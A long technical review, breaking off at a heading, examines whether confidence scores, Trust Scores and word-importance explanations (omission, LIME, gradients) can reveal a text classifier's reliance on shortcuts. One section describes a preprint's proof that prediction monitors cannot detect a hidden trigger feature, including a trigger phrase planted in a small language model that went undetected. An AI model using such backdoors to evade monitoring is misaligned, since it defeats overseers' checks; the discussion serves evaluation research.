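A classifier can have zero calibration error on its test data while predicting "atheism" with 0.99 confidence whenever it finds the word "posting". On web pages where that word was equally common in both classes, it would make the same prediction with the same confidence and be right half the time.

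The same method works with any feature. A rule could group posts by length and report how often each class occurs at that length, and it would be calibrated on similar posts.

Improving a classifier's calibration doesn't make its confidence more informative about its reasons. Dhar and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident when they classify texts from a few labelled examples in the prompt. They trained a small network to correct the confidence, and with randomly chosen examples it cut the calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%. The network receives five numbers at each step: the two highest class probabilities and three measures of how well the model did on the previous example. It doesn't receive the text, so it can detect overconfidence on a task but can't detect that the model is using a header.

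In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) compared calibration with shortcut use in five language models, including BERT, which they trained on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the three words that an explanation method ranked highest for it were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted class in the data. On AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions were shortcut-based.

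This is less damning than it sounds because the definition of a shortcut is very broad. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut for a positive review, and Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that words like "President" can be genuine cues for world news. Many of these predictions would probably count as trustworthy in the sense TOWER and TOKI use.

Their broader conclusion, that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, is also doubtful. On a hate speech dataset, the models relied on shortcuts just as often, but their calibration errors were between 0.36 and 0.48. The errors on the two-class tasks are hard to believe. On one set of film reviews, BART has an F1 score of about 94% and a calibration error of 0.45. It would have to be right almost every time with confidences barely above 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes.

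In the same experiment, DeBERTa did about equally well on AG News and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for. Its F1 scores were 95% and 94%, and its calibration errors were 0.01 and 0.03. But its shortcuts on AG News were more often content words, while on TREC it relied more on function words and punctuation, a difference nobody could have learned from the calibration errors. Function words may be reasonable evidence on TREC, since "who" suggests that the answer is a person.

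### Predicting errors

Confidence is more useful for its usual purpose of separating right predictions from wrong ones on familiar data. One way to measure this separation is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of right predictions that pass each confidence threshold against the share of wrong predictions that pass it. If confidence carries no information about which predictions are right, the two shares are equal at every threshold and the curve follows the diagonal. The better the separation, the closer the curve gets to the top-left corner, where every right prediction passes and no wrong one does. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

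Cook and Song tested eleven open-weight language models on five datasets, including 20 Newsgroups. Confidence computed from label probabilities gave average areas under the curve between 0.74 and 0.77. Stated confidence and repeated sampling did worse, at 0.57 to 0.66. The best-calibrated method asked the model to pick one of five phrases ranging from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", but it was significantly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always picked the same phrase could be well calibrated if the phrase matched its accuracy, but its confidence would not help find errors.

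An area of 0.75 is good enough to help decide which texts a person should read first, though it is far from perfect. Dhar and colleagues suggest this kind of use, in which a system passes a case to a human expert when its confidence is low. Using confidence this way also takes little extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

### Confidence and trustworthiness

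A confidence threshold would have missed the problem with the Amazon review from Tung and colleagues. The classifier confidently and correctly labelled it "negative", but switched to "positive" when the researchers deleted some of the unrelated words LIME had highlighted. If the original confidence was 0.90, for example, "negative" was ahead by 2.2 in log-odds, and deleting a few words moved the balance by more than that. The complaints were still in the review, but they weren't enough to keep the prediction "negative". Some of the shift may have come from the deletions making the sentences ungrammatical, rather than from the loss of the particular words.

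Tung and colleagues then tested whether confidence separates trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions in general. They grouped the correct predictions in their benchmark by confidence and compared them with the labels derived from human judgments. The shares varied a lot between datasets:

| Confidence | Share of predictions labelled trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 76% to 99% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 49% to 91% |
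| Below 0.8 | 51% to 92% |

Between 2% and 29% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were untrustworthy. A check that flagged only predictions below 0.8 would miss all of them, and at least half of the predictions it flagged would be false alarms.

High-confidence predictions were more often trustworthy, but the ranges make it hard to tell how much of this is due to confidence, because the share of trustworthy predictions already differed greatly between the sets. It is fairer to compare predictions within each set, which the researchers' results for a baseline called Naive make possible. Naive passes a prediction if its confidence is at least 0.9 and flags it otherwise.

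| Set | Trustworthy, all predictions | Trustworthy, those Naive passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 86.9% | 89.3% | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.533 |
| CAMS | 62.0% | 76.8% | 0.543 | 0.732 | 0.631 |
| HateXplain | 90.8% | 94.2% | 0.645 | 0.605 | 0.624 |
| Software issues | 98.0% | 98.3% | 0.959 | 0.200 | 0.438 |
| TOKI's own set | 92.2% | 92.5% | 0.925 | 0.105 | 0.312 |

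(The G-mean for the software issues follows from the sensitivity and specificity beside it. Tung and colleagues print 0.312, the same figure as for their own set, which looks like a copying error.)

On TOKI's own set, Naive caught 2 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions and wrongly flagged 17 of the 226 trustworthy ones. Its accuracy was 86%, while labeling every prediction trustworthy would have scored 92%. The researchers picked the threshold of 0.9 because it gave the best G-mean on this benchmark, so Naive had an advantage it wouldn't have on new data.

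They also drew ROC curves that compared trustworthy with untrustworthy predictions instead of right with wrong ones. They describe the curves as close to the diagonal, except that the one for the software issues was slightly better and the one for their own set fell below it. A curve below the diagonal would mean that untrustworthy predictions tended to have higher confidence than trustworthy ones. With only 19 untrustworthy predictions, this could easily be chance, since the area under such a curve has a standard error of about 0.07 when confidence is unrelated to trustworthiness.

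"Close to the diagonal" seems too harsh a description for CAMS and HateXplain. At the 0.9 confidence threshold, 54% of the trustworthy predictions in CAMS pass, compared with 27% of the untrustworthy ones. In HateXplain, 65% and 40% pass. Both sets are large, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. If many of the CAMS classifier's correct answers are lucky guesses, as its low accuracy suggests, they probably also have low confidence, which would then help identify untrustworthy predictions.

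Confidence therefore helps indicate trustworthiness for some classifiers, but not well enough to replace a reader. In HateXplain, where Naive does comparatively well, it wrongly flags about 1,070 trustworthy predictions while catching 184 untrustworthy ones. The benchmark also contains only correct predictions, which excludes the errors that confidence is most useful for finding. Excluding them is the right way to test a classifier's reasons, but it means the poor scores shouldn't count against using confidence to predict mistakes.

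### Confidence in nonsense

If high confidence required good evidence, removing that evidence should lower the confidence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. They ranked the words by importance with a fast approximation of word omission, deleted the least important one, and repeated both steps for as long as the prediction stayed the same.

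One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage, with a confidence of 0.78. After the procedure cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

The researchers repeated this on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reduced questions and sentences were often only one or two words long. The models' confidence rose on the questions about images and fell slightly on the other two tasks.

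People did much worse on the reduced versions. For each task, the researchers gave one group of crowdworkers 200 examples that the model had got right and gave another group the reduced versions. The workers' F1 score fell from 81% to 32% on the questions about passages, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on the questions about images. When workers compared a reduced version with one randomly cut to the same length, they showed little preference for either.

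Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to give meaningless inputs low confidence. When they trained the models further to have low confidence on reduced examples, accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the reduced versions became longer. For questions about passages, the average length of the reduced question rose from 2.3 words to 5.0.

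The experiment shows that a model can be highly confident about an input that gives a person almost no basis for an answer. It doesn't show that the model originally relied on "did", because the passage was still there in full, and a model may guess well from a passage that contains only one likely answer. The models are also from 2018, and only the sentence task is classification with a fixed set of classes.

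### The Trust Score

Another approach is to ignore the classifier's own probabilities and compare the new example with the training data. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, do this with a Trust Score. They first discard a fraction of each class's training examples that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. Then they calculate

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

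If an example lies 2 units from the predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class, its score is 3. If the distances are reversed, its score is one third, which suggests the classifier may have made a mistake.

On five small tabular datasets, the score was better than confidence at identifying both right and wrong predictions. On images, which have many more dimensions, it offered little or no improvement, and the results for CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, were essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) presents a later method that combines an example's neighbours with the classifier's output.

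A high Trust Score is not evidence that a classifier has good reasons for its prediction. A post with "NNTP-Posting-Host" in its header will tend to lie near other posts with the same header, and most of those are about atheism. A prediction of atheism would then score highly because of the header. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for that kind of data, but the best possible classifier for the newsgroup archive would use the headers too.

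### A limit on monitoring predictions

In their August 2026 preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis claim a general proof that monitoring predictions is not enough. Their argument uses two models with one hidden difference. A text version would be two classifiers that are identical except that the second gives a large weight to "zebra", a word that never occurs in the test data. Both produce the same scores on every test text, so they have the same accuracy, confidence and calibration.

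A monitor that has only the test texts, their true classes and the classifiers' outputs receives the same information about both classifiers. If it raises an alarm about the second classifier 30% of the time, it must also raise one about the first 30% of the time, so it can't do better than chance at telling them apart. The difference appears only when texts with "zebra" arrive. When the researchers activated the hidden feature in a demonstration with artificial data, the compromised model's accuracy was 0.41 and the reliable model's was 0.82.

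The proof is correct but narrower than the paper's title. It shows that such a pair of models exists, but not that such pairs are common. The hidden feature must be absent from the test data, although a second theorem gives an approximate result for features that are nearly absent. The result also assumes that the monitor finishes before the data change and can't inspect the model's weights or choose inputs to test it on. The newsgroup classifier is not an example of the theorem because "posting" is common in the newsgroup posts.

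Word lists wouldn't distinguish the theorem's two classifiers either. LIME makes its altered copies only by removing words, so the copies would never contain "zebra" and both classifiers would get the same lists. TOWER and TOKI would therefore pass both or flag both. Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar limitation in their own method when they planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Planting the phrase raised the trigger's success rate from 39% to 99% but hardly changed the prediction measures on clean texts. Their check on the model's explanations, run on the same clean texts, didn't reveal the trigger either.

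Explanations have a clearer advantage when the suspicious word is present. Suppose "Posting" and "atheist" always occur together in an archive, and one classifier relies on "Posting" as much as another relies on "atheist". Both classifiers have the same confidence on every post. Deleting "Posting" from a copy of a post changes the first classifier's output but not the second's, so a method like LIME can tell them apart.

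## Whether highlighted words are the words the classifier used

An importance score is only an estimate, and different methods estimate different things. TOWER and TOKI use the scores without checking them, so if the highest scores belong to words the classifier hardly used, both systems examine the wrong words.

Tung and colleagues ran TOKI with three explanation methods: word omission, LIME and gradients. Each can go wrong on quite ordinary sentences.

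### Word omission

The simplest method comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who erased parts of a network's input or internal representation and measured the effect on its decision. For a single word w,

importance(w) = p(class | whole text) − p(class | text without w).

If a classifier has a confidence of 0.90 that a review is negative, and deleting "boring" lowers this to 0.60, then "boring" scores 0.30. A score below zero means that deleting the word raises the confidence. Scoring a 50-word text takes 51 runs of the classifier.

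Omission fails when two words supply the same evidence. For example, an invented classifier has 0.90 confidence in "negative" if the text contains "dull" or "boring" and 0.50 if it contains neither. In the sentence "A dull and boring film", deleting either word leaves the other in place, so the confidence stays at 0.90 and both words score 0. The other three words also score 0 because the classifier ignores them, so the scores don't distinguish the two words that determine the prediction from the three that have no effect.

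This is unlikely to be rare. An angry reviewer usually makes the same complaint several times, and then no single word is indispensable.

### LIME

LIME deletes several words at once, so some of its copies will lack both "dull" and "boring". It works in four steps:

1. Make copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted. Tung and colleagues used 5,000 copies for each prediction.
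2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its confidence in the class it originally predicted.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded confidences from the words that remain. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The linear model has the form g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME looks for the g that minimises

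Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the copies, f(z) is the classifier's confidence on a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity that keeps the list of words short. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls g a surrogate model. It stands in for the classifier only near the original text, and the textbook warns that it can be very different from the network it approximates.

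With five words there are just 32 ways to keep or delete each one, so the example needs no random sampling. Suppose all 32 copies have equal weight and there is no complexity penalty. They fall into four groups of eight:

| Words the copy keeps | Classifier's confidence in "negative" | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" and "boring" | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| "dull" but not "boring" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
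| "boring" but not "dull" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The best fit starts from 0.60 and adds 0.20 for "dull" and 0.20 for "boring". The other words score 0. LIME has found the right two words, but its estimate for the full sentence is 1.00, while the classifier's confidence is 0.90. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) list as one of LIME's shortcomings that the contributions it assigns to words often don't add up to the model's actual output.

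A related method, SHAP, avoids this by design. It starts from the classifier's confidence on an empty text and averages each word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. In the example, it gives 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20, which is exactly 0.90. The computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of words, so in practice SHAP is an approximation too.

LIME's scores also depend on the copies' weights. "Dull" and "boring" get 0.13 each instead of 0.20 if every deleted word halves a copy's weight, and 0.04 if every deleted word cuts it to a tenth. Only copies that lack both words show that the classifier needs one of them, and those copies count for very little when each deletion cuts the weight sharply. LIME then behaves much like omission. No weighting is obviously correct, and *CLIMAX* (2023) describes the choice of neighbourhood as a challenge for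 LIME.

For longer texts, LIME can't try every combination, since 50 words allow about 10¹⁵ of them. It draws copies at random instead, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different scores. In the example, "film" should score 0, but chance would typically put its score off by about 0.02 with 100 random copies and about 0.003 with 5,000. Either error is negligible next to a score of 0.20. But a long review may contain dozens of words whose true scores are around 0.02, so a list of the top ten could easily change from one run to the next.

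### Negation and other interactions

The sentence "The film was not good" causes a different problem. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "negative" depends on two of the words as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Words the copy keeps | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.90 |
| "not" but not "good" | 0.60 |
| "good" but not "not" | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Omission gives "not" a score of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and "good" a score of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. LIME with equal weights compares averages instead. Copies with "not" average 0.75 and copies without it 0.30, so "not" scores 0.45. Copies with "good" average 0.50 and copies without it 0.55, so "good" scores −0.05.

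So omission scores "good" as a fairly strong reason for the label "negative", while LIME scores it as a weak reason against that label. Both calculations are correct, but omission measures what "good" contributes when "not" is present, and LIME averages over copies with and without "not". The classifier treated "not good" as a unit, which a list with one number per word cannot express. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge this limit of word scores in general. Some newer methods, including a variant of SHAP that Dhaini and colleagues tested, also score combinations of words, but TOWER and TOKI work with single words.

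With either method, an automated check could flag a sensible prediction here, because most of the importance belongs to "not" and the check might treat "not" as a function word unrelated to the class.

### Gradients

A neural classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. Calculating it for all the words takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is much faster than rerunning the classifier on altered texts. However, no real word has an embedding only a tiny step away from that of a word like "boring", so the gradient describes how the classifier would respond to inputs that never occur. This may differ from how it responds when the word is missing.

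The gradient also gives every word hundreds of numbers, and researchers have disagreed about how to turn them into a single score. Two options are the mean and the length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A gradient of (3, −4) has a mean of −0.5 and a length of 5. A gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of 0, because the entries cancel out, but a length of about 4.2. Some researchers have rejected the length because it is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the predicted class.

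Two common variants also use the embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. Integrated gradients does something similar, but with the average of many gradients taken at points between a blank text and the real one. Averaging helps when the output has levelled off, because the gradient at the real text can then be close to zero even for a word that matters a lot.

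### Planted shortcuts in text

With an ordinary classifier nobody knows which words it really used, so there is nothing to compare the highlights with. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting the cue themselves. They took three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added 20% more examples, made by inserting invented words into existing texts at random positions and setting the label according to those words. They used three kinds of shortcut:

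- **One word.** Each class has its own invented word, and its presence determines the label.
- **A word in context.** The class's word counts only if a further invented word is also present.
- **An ordered pair.** Two invented words appear together, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-word versions imitate phrases like "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. The researchers also inserted single words from the pairs into ordinary texts without changing the texts' labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one word alone.

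Tests confirmed that the classifiers had learned the planted words as shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT models trained with the shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The planted words were therefore necessary and sufficient for that accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

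A faithful method should put the planted words at the top of its list. The researchers measured the share of planted words that each method ranked first, or in the top two for the two-word shortcuts. The table gives the range for BERT across the three datasets. The versions of LIME used 3,000 copies.

| Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
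| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, words replaced by a placeholder | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, words deleted | 0.94–1.00 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.58–0.74 |

LIME is very good at finding a single planted word, the case most like "Posting", if it uses enough copies. With 100 copies and a placeholder, it found the planted word in only 67% of the toxicity comments, compared with 100% for 3,000 copies. This is the best evidence that an automated check built on LIME can be based on the words the classifier used, at least when the shortcut is simple.

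The results for two-word shortcuts are less reassuring. On full film reviews, LIME with a placeholder found 77% of the planted words for the word-in-context shortcut, but a reader had to go down 97 places in the ranking on average to reach both words. A list of ten words, the length TOKI used for most of its benchmark, would often contain only one of them.

Scoring words by the length of the gradient almost always found the planted words, while using the mean of the same gradient missed more than half. This difference is larger than the differences between most of the methods. Bastings and colleagues think it explains why another team, which had used means, found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

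However, the length is not the best choice for every classifier. On an LSTM, an older type of network, it found the single planted word in the toxicity comments 37% of the time, while gradient times input found the planted word every time on all three datasets. But gradient times input did badly on BERT, so a method's good result on one classifier is weak evidence that it will work on another.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers ran each configuration once, on two-class tasks in English, and didn't test omission. The planted words always determined the label, whereas "Posting" is only one of the things in a post that a classifier could use. The scores also cover only the top of the list, so they don't show whether the other eight or nine words in a typical explanation mean anything.

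### Planted signals in images

Explanations may be less useful if the developer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

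One study used a visual similarity score to measure how closely highlighted regions matched a tag on hand X-rays. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are moderate, and scores above 0.75 are high. When models relied on the tag, the highlights scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But the highlights for normal models, which didn't rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A method can apparently highlight something because it is conspicuous, even when the model doesn't use it. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on background blur.

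The researchers also showed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use, and some had been warned about possible spurious signals. For the dog classifier that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with highlighted regions, whether or not participants had been warned. Participants rejected the model, with a median rating of 2, only when they had been warned and were also shown results from a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance.

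This effect is much weaker than in the husky experiment, where most of the students recognised the snow. Perhaps snow is easier to name than a tag or a blur. Words are even easier, because a person can read "Posting" in a list. The human results may therefore be too pessimistic for text. The false alarms are more worrying for an automated check, because the program can use only the highlights.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some kinds of explanation may detect spurious correlations the user doesn't know about. It also proposes a way to compare different kinds on the same task. But explanation methods can also be deliberately misled, so a good result on an honestly trained model doesn't carry over to one whose maker wants to hide something.

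### More recent tests

Researchers can also test faithfulness without planting anything, by altering the highlighted words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Dhaini and colleagues did this for their eight methods in 2025, using four measures. The first disturbs the important words and should produce a large change in the output. The second disturbs the other words and should produce a small one. The third and fourth mask or drop the most important words progressively, and a lower score is better because it means performance falls faster. The table shows four of the methods:

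| Method | Important words disturbed (higher is better) | Other words disturbed (lower is better) | Progressive masking (lower is better) | Progressive dropping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 |

Plain gradients were the best of the eight methods on the first two measures and the worst on the last. LIME was the worst on the first and the best on the third. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with that on a reference input, led only on progressive dropping. It came seventh on the first measure and sixth on the second, so the results don't support Dhaini and colleagues' claim that it achieved the highest faithfulness overall, particularly on those two measures. The tests seem to rest on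 different definitions of faithfulness, so a claim that a method "is faithful" needs to name the test.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness inside language models. It compares importance scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no significant correlation with its direction. These are features of the model's internal activity rather than words, so the numbers don't transfer to LIME's word lists. But the result for direction resembles the problem with "good" in "not good", where even the sign depended on the method.

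For large language models, another option is to ask the model to explain its answer. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared such explanations by DeepSeek-R1 with the words that a simple linear classifier treats as evidence for the same label. Patil notes that agreement with an outside classifier is not the same as faithfulness. In a side experiment on news stories that illustrates this, the language model's accuracy was 84.8% after the linear classifier's strongest supporting words were removed and 85.4% after random words were removed. Either the language model hardly used the supporting words, or the rest of the text was enough without them, as with "dull" and "boring".

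### TOKI with three explanation methods

Tung and colleagues list faithfulness as a threat to the validity of their results, and say they assessed it by evaluating TOKI with LIME, omission and gradients. The choice made a big difference to the G-mean:

| Set | LIME | Omission | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's posts and reviews | 0.789 | 0.612 | 0.587 |
| CAMS | 0.854 | 0.733 | 0.599 |
| HateXplain | 0.797 | 0.697 | 0.550 |

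LIME did best on all three sets but took much longer to run. On a laptop, labelling one CAMS prediction took about 115 seconds with LIME, 16 seconds with omission and 1.6 seconds with gradients. Generating the explanations took nearly all of this time.

The G-means in the table measure agreement with labels based on human judgments. Those labels contain no information about which words a classifier used, so the table is not evidence that LIME is the most faithful. In CAMS and HateXplain, the labels come from the overlap between the highlighted words and the passages that annotators marked, so both the label and TOKI's verdict depend on the highlights.

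Suppose an explanation method ignores the classifier and picks words at random. For the invented post about losing a job, it might pick "company", "let", "me" and "go". These overlap with the marked passage, which makes the label "trustworthy" more likely, and some are related to "jobs and careers", which makes TOKI more likely to pass the prediction. If it picks other words, both outcomes become less likely. TOKI could therefore agree with such labels much more often than chance, even though the highlights reveal nothing about the classifier.

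The published results also suggest that the three methods faced different labels. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many predictions are trustworthy, so

share trustworthy = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity).

For CAMS with gradients, this is (0.539 − 0.719) / (0.499 − 0.719), or 82%. The same calculation gives 62% with LIME and 53% with omission. For HateXplain, it gives 91% with LIME, 87% with omission and 25% with gradients. If all three methods had been scored against the same set of labels, the three percentages for each dataset would have been the same.

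On HateXplain, LIME's highlights suggest that the classifier relies mostly on the words people marked, while the gradients suggest that it relies mostly on other words. These can hardly both be accurate descriptions of the same classifier, and the G-mean cannot show which is closer to the truth.

The low scores for gradients may also be weak evidence about gradients in general. Tung and colleagues say only that they used the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not how they reduced it to one number per word. Their classifiers for CAMS and HateXplain are both versions of BERT, and for BERT, the gradient's length was better than LIME at finding planted words, while its mean was far worse.

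### Wrong highlights and wrong verdicts

An unfaithful explanation can make a check pass a bad prediction. Suppose a newsgroup post contains both "Posting" and "Host" in its header, and a classifier predicts "atheism" with a confidence of 0.95 if it finds either. Deleting only one of them doesn't change the confidence, so omission gives both a score of 0. If deleting "morality" from the body lowers the confidence to 0.93, that word scores 0.02 and ranks first. A check that compares "morality" with "atheism" will probably find the two related and pass the prediction, which rests almost entirely on the header.

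The opposite error is just as possible. A classifier may predict "Christianity" from "church" and "prayer" when either word would be enough, so removing one hardly changes the prediction. If omission then gives its highest score to an incidental word like "thanks", the check will flag the prediction, even though a person who knew the classifier's real reasons would accept it.

In both cases the program receives a list of words with scores and the name of a class. It could receive the same list from a classifier that does rely on "morality" or "thanks", and it would have to return the same verdict. Better embeddings wouldn't help, because the list doesn't show whether the classifier used those words. Someone would have to test the classifier itself, for example by deleting "Posting" and "Host" together.

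## Comparing highlighted words with the name of the class

Even a faithful list of highlighted words doesn't show whether the words are related to the class. The simplest way for a program to check this is to compare each word with the name of the class. TOWER does this with word embeddings, which works only if a high cosine similarity indicates that the word and the name are related.

### Related words and similar words

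Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, treat similarity as a special case of relatedness. A bank and a trust company are related because they are similar. Two things can also be related because one is part of the other ("wheel" and "car"), because they are opposites ("hot" and "cold"), or simply because people associate them ("penguin" and "Antarctica"). Cars seem more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles, although they are more similar to bicycles.

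A check on a classifier's reasons should count words related to the class name, not only synonyms and near-synonyms. For example, "goalkeeper" is a good reason to file a news story under "sports", though the two words aren't close in meaning.

Embeddings place words together if they occur in similar contexts, so they measure neither notion directly. Budanitsky and Hirst call this property distributional similarity and consider it a poor substitute for relatedness. A writer can usually replace a word with one that shares most of its contexts, but often can't replace it with a related word. For example, a house has windows, but few sentences about a house still make sense if "window" replaces "house".

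The results also depend on the texts used. In one collection of news stories, "westerner" was measured as close to "captive" because more than half of the westerners mentioned were being held captive. A standard embedding also gives a word one list of numbers for all its senses, but words are related in particular senses. For example, "positive" can describe a review, a medical test or an electric charge.

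Budanitsky and Hirst report an experiment in which ten distributional measures had correlations of 0.26 to 0.62 with people's ratings of word pairs. Measures based on WordNet, a database that links English words by their meanings, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.85. The experiment dates from 2003, so it is weak evidence of how well more recent embeddings would do.

### Opposites

Opposites are a particular problem because they fit into the same sentences. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold".

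TOWER uses GloVe as one of its embedding models. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe include "inexpensive", and that the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west".

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing embeddings using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, while limiting changes to the distances between nearby words. For antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), where d is one minus the cosine similarity. If "expensive" and "cheaper" have a similarity of 0.7, then d is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty reaches zero when the two word vectors are at right angles. Counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with human ratings of similarity from 0.41 to 0.58.

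This doesn't necessarily make the embeddings better for TOWER. Mrkšić and colleagues point out that opposites are related but not similar, and they don't expect embeddings tuned for similarity to do better on relatedness. Even a perfect measure of relatedness would have trouble with sentiment, because "terrible" is related to "positive" as its near-opposite. A check using that measure could pass a classifier that treated "terrible" as a sign of a positive review. When two classes are opposites, a check has to identify which class a word indicates, and relatedness to one class name isn't enough to do that.

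Cosine similarity also does a poor job of separating synonyms from antonyms in more recent language models. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) computed the cosine similarity of synonym and antonym pairs at several depths inside Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Beyond the input layer, the two kinds of pair were nearly indistinguishable, apart from a slight difference at Llama's final layer. The models do contain much of the information needed to tell them apart, however. When Diera and Scherp placed the word pairs in short sentences and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, it recognised up to 98% of the antonym pairs and up to 74% of the synonym pairs in Llama.

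Words from the same category can cause similar confusion. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), "cat" and "dog" can look as close as real synonyms, so a simple similarity threshold is unreliable for finding synonyms. A check of a sports news classifier could therefore accept "hockey" as a reason for predicting the class "baseball".

### What a cosine depends on

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make a more basic objection. They study linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model gives each user and each item a list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries of their two lists and adding the products.

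Suppose two films have the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the films' cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first entry of every film by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1, 2). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the films' similarity is now 0.8. If training could equally well produce either version, the cosine is arbitrary.

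Steck and colleagues show that a common training method that penalises large numbers in each list separately gives a unique answer, though not necessarily the best one for measuring meaning. They prove their results only for linear models but expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Their work suggests that a similarity of 0.4 may mean different things in different embedding models, and that each model needs testing on real word pairs. It is not evidence that GloVe's similarities are arbitrary.

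Word frequency can also affect similarity scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of common words, compared with human judgments. This could affect TOKI, which uses BERT embeddings (TOWER doesn't), because class names tend to be common words.

### How TOWER reaches a verdict

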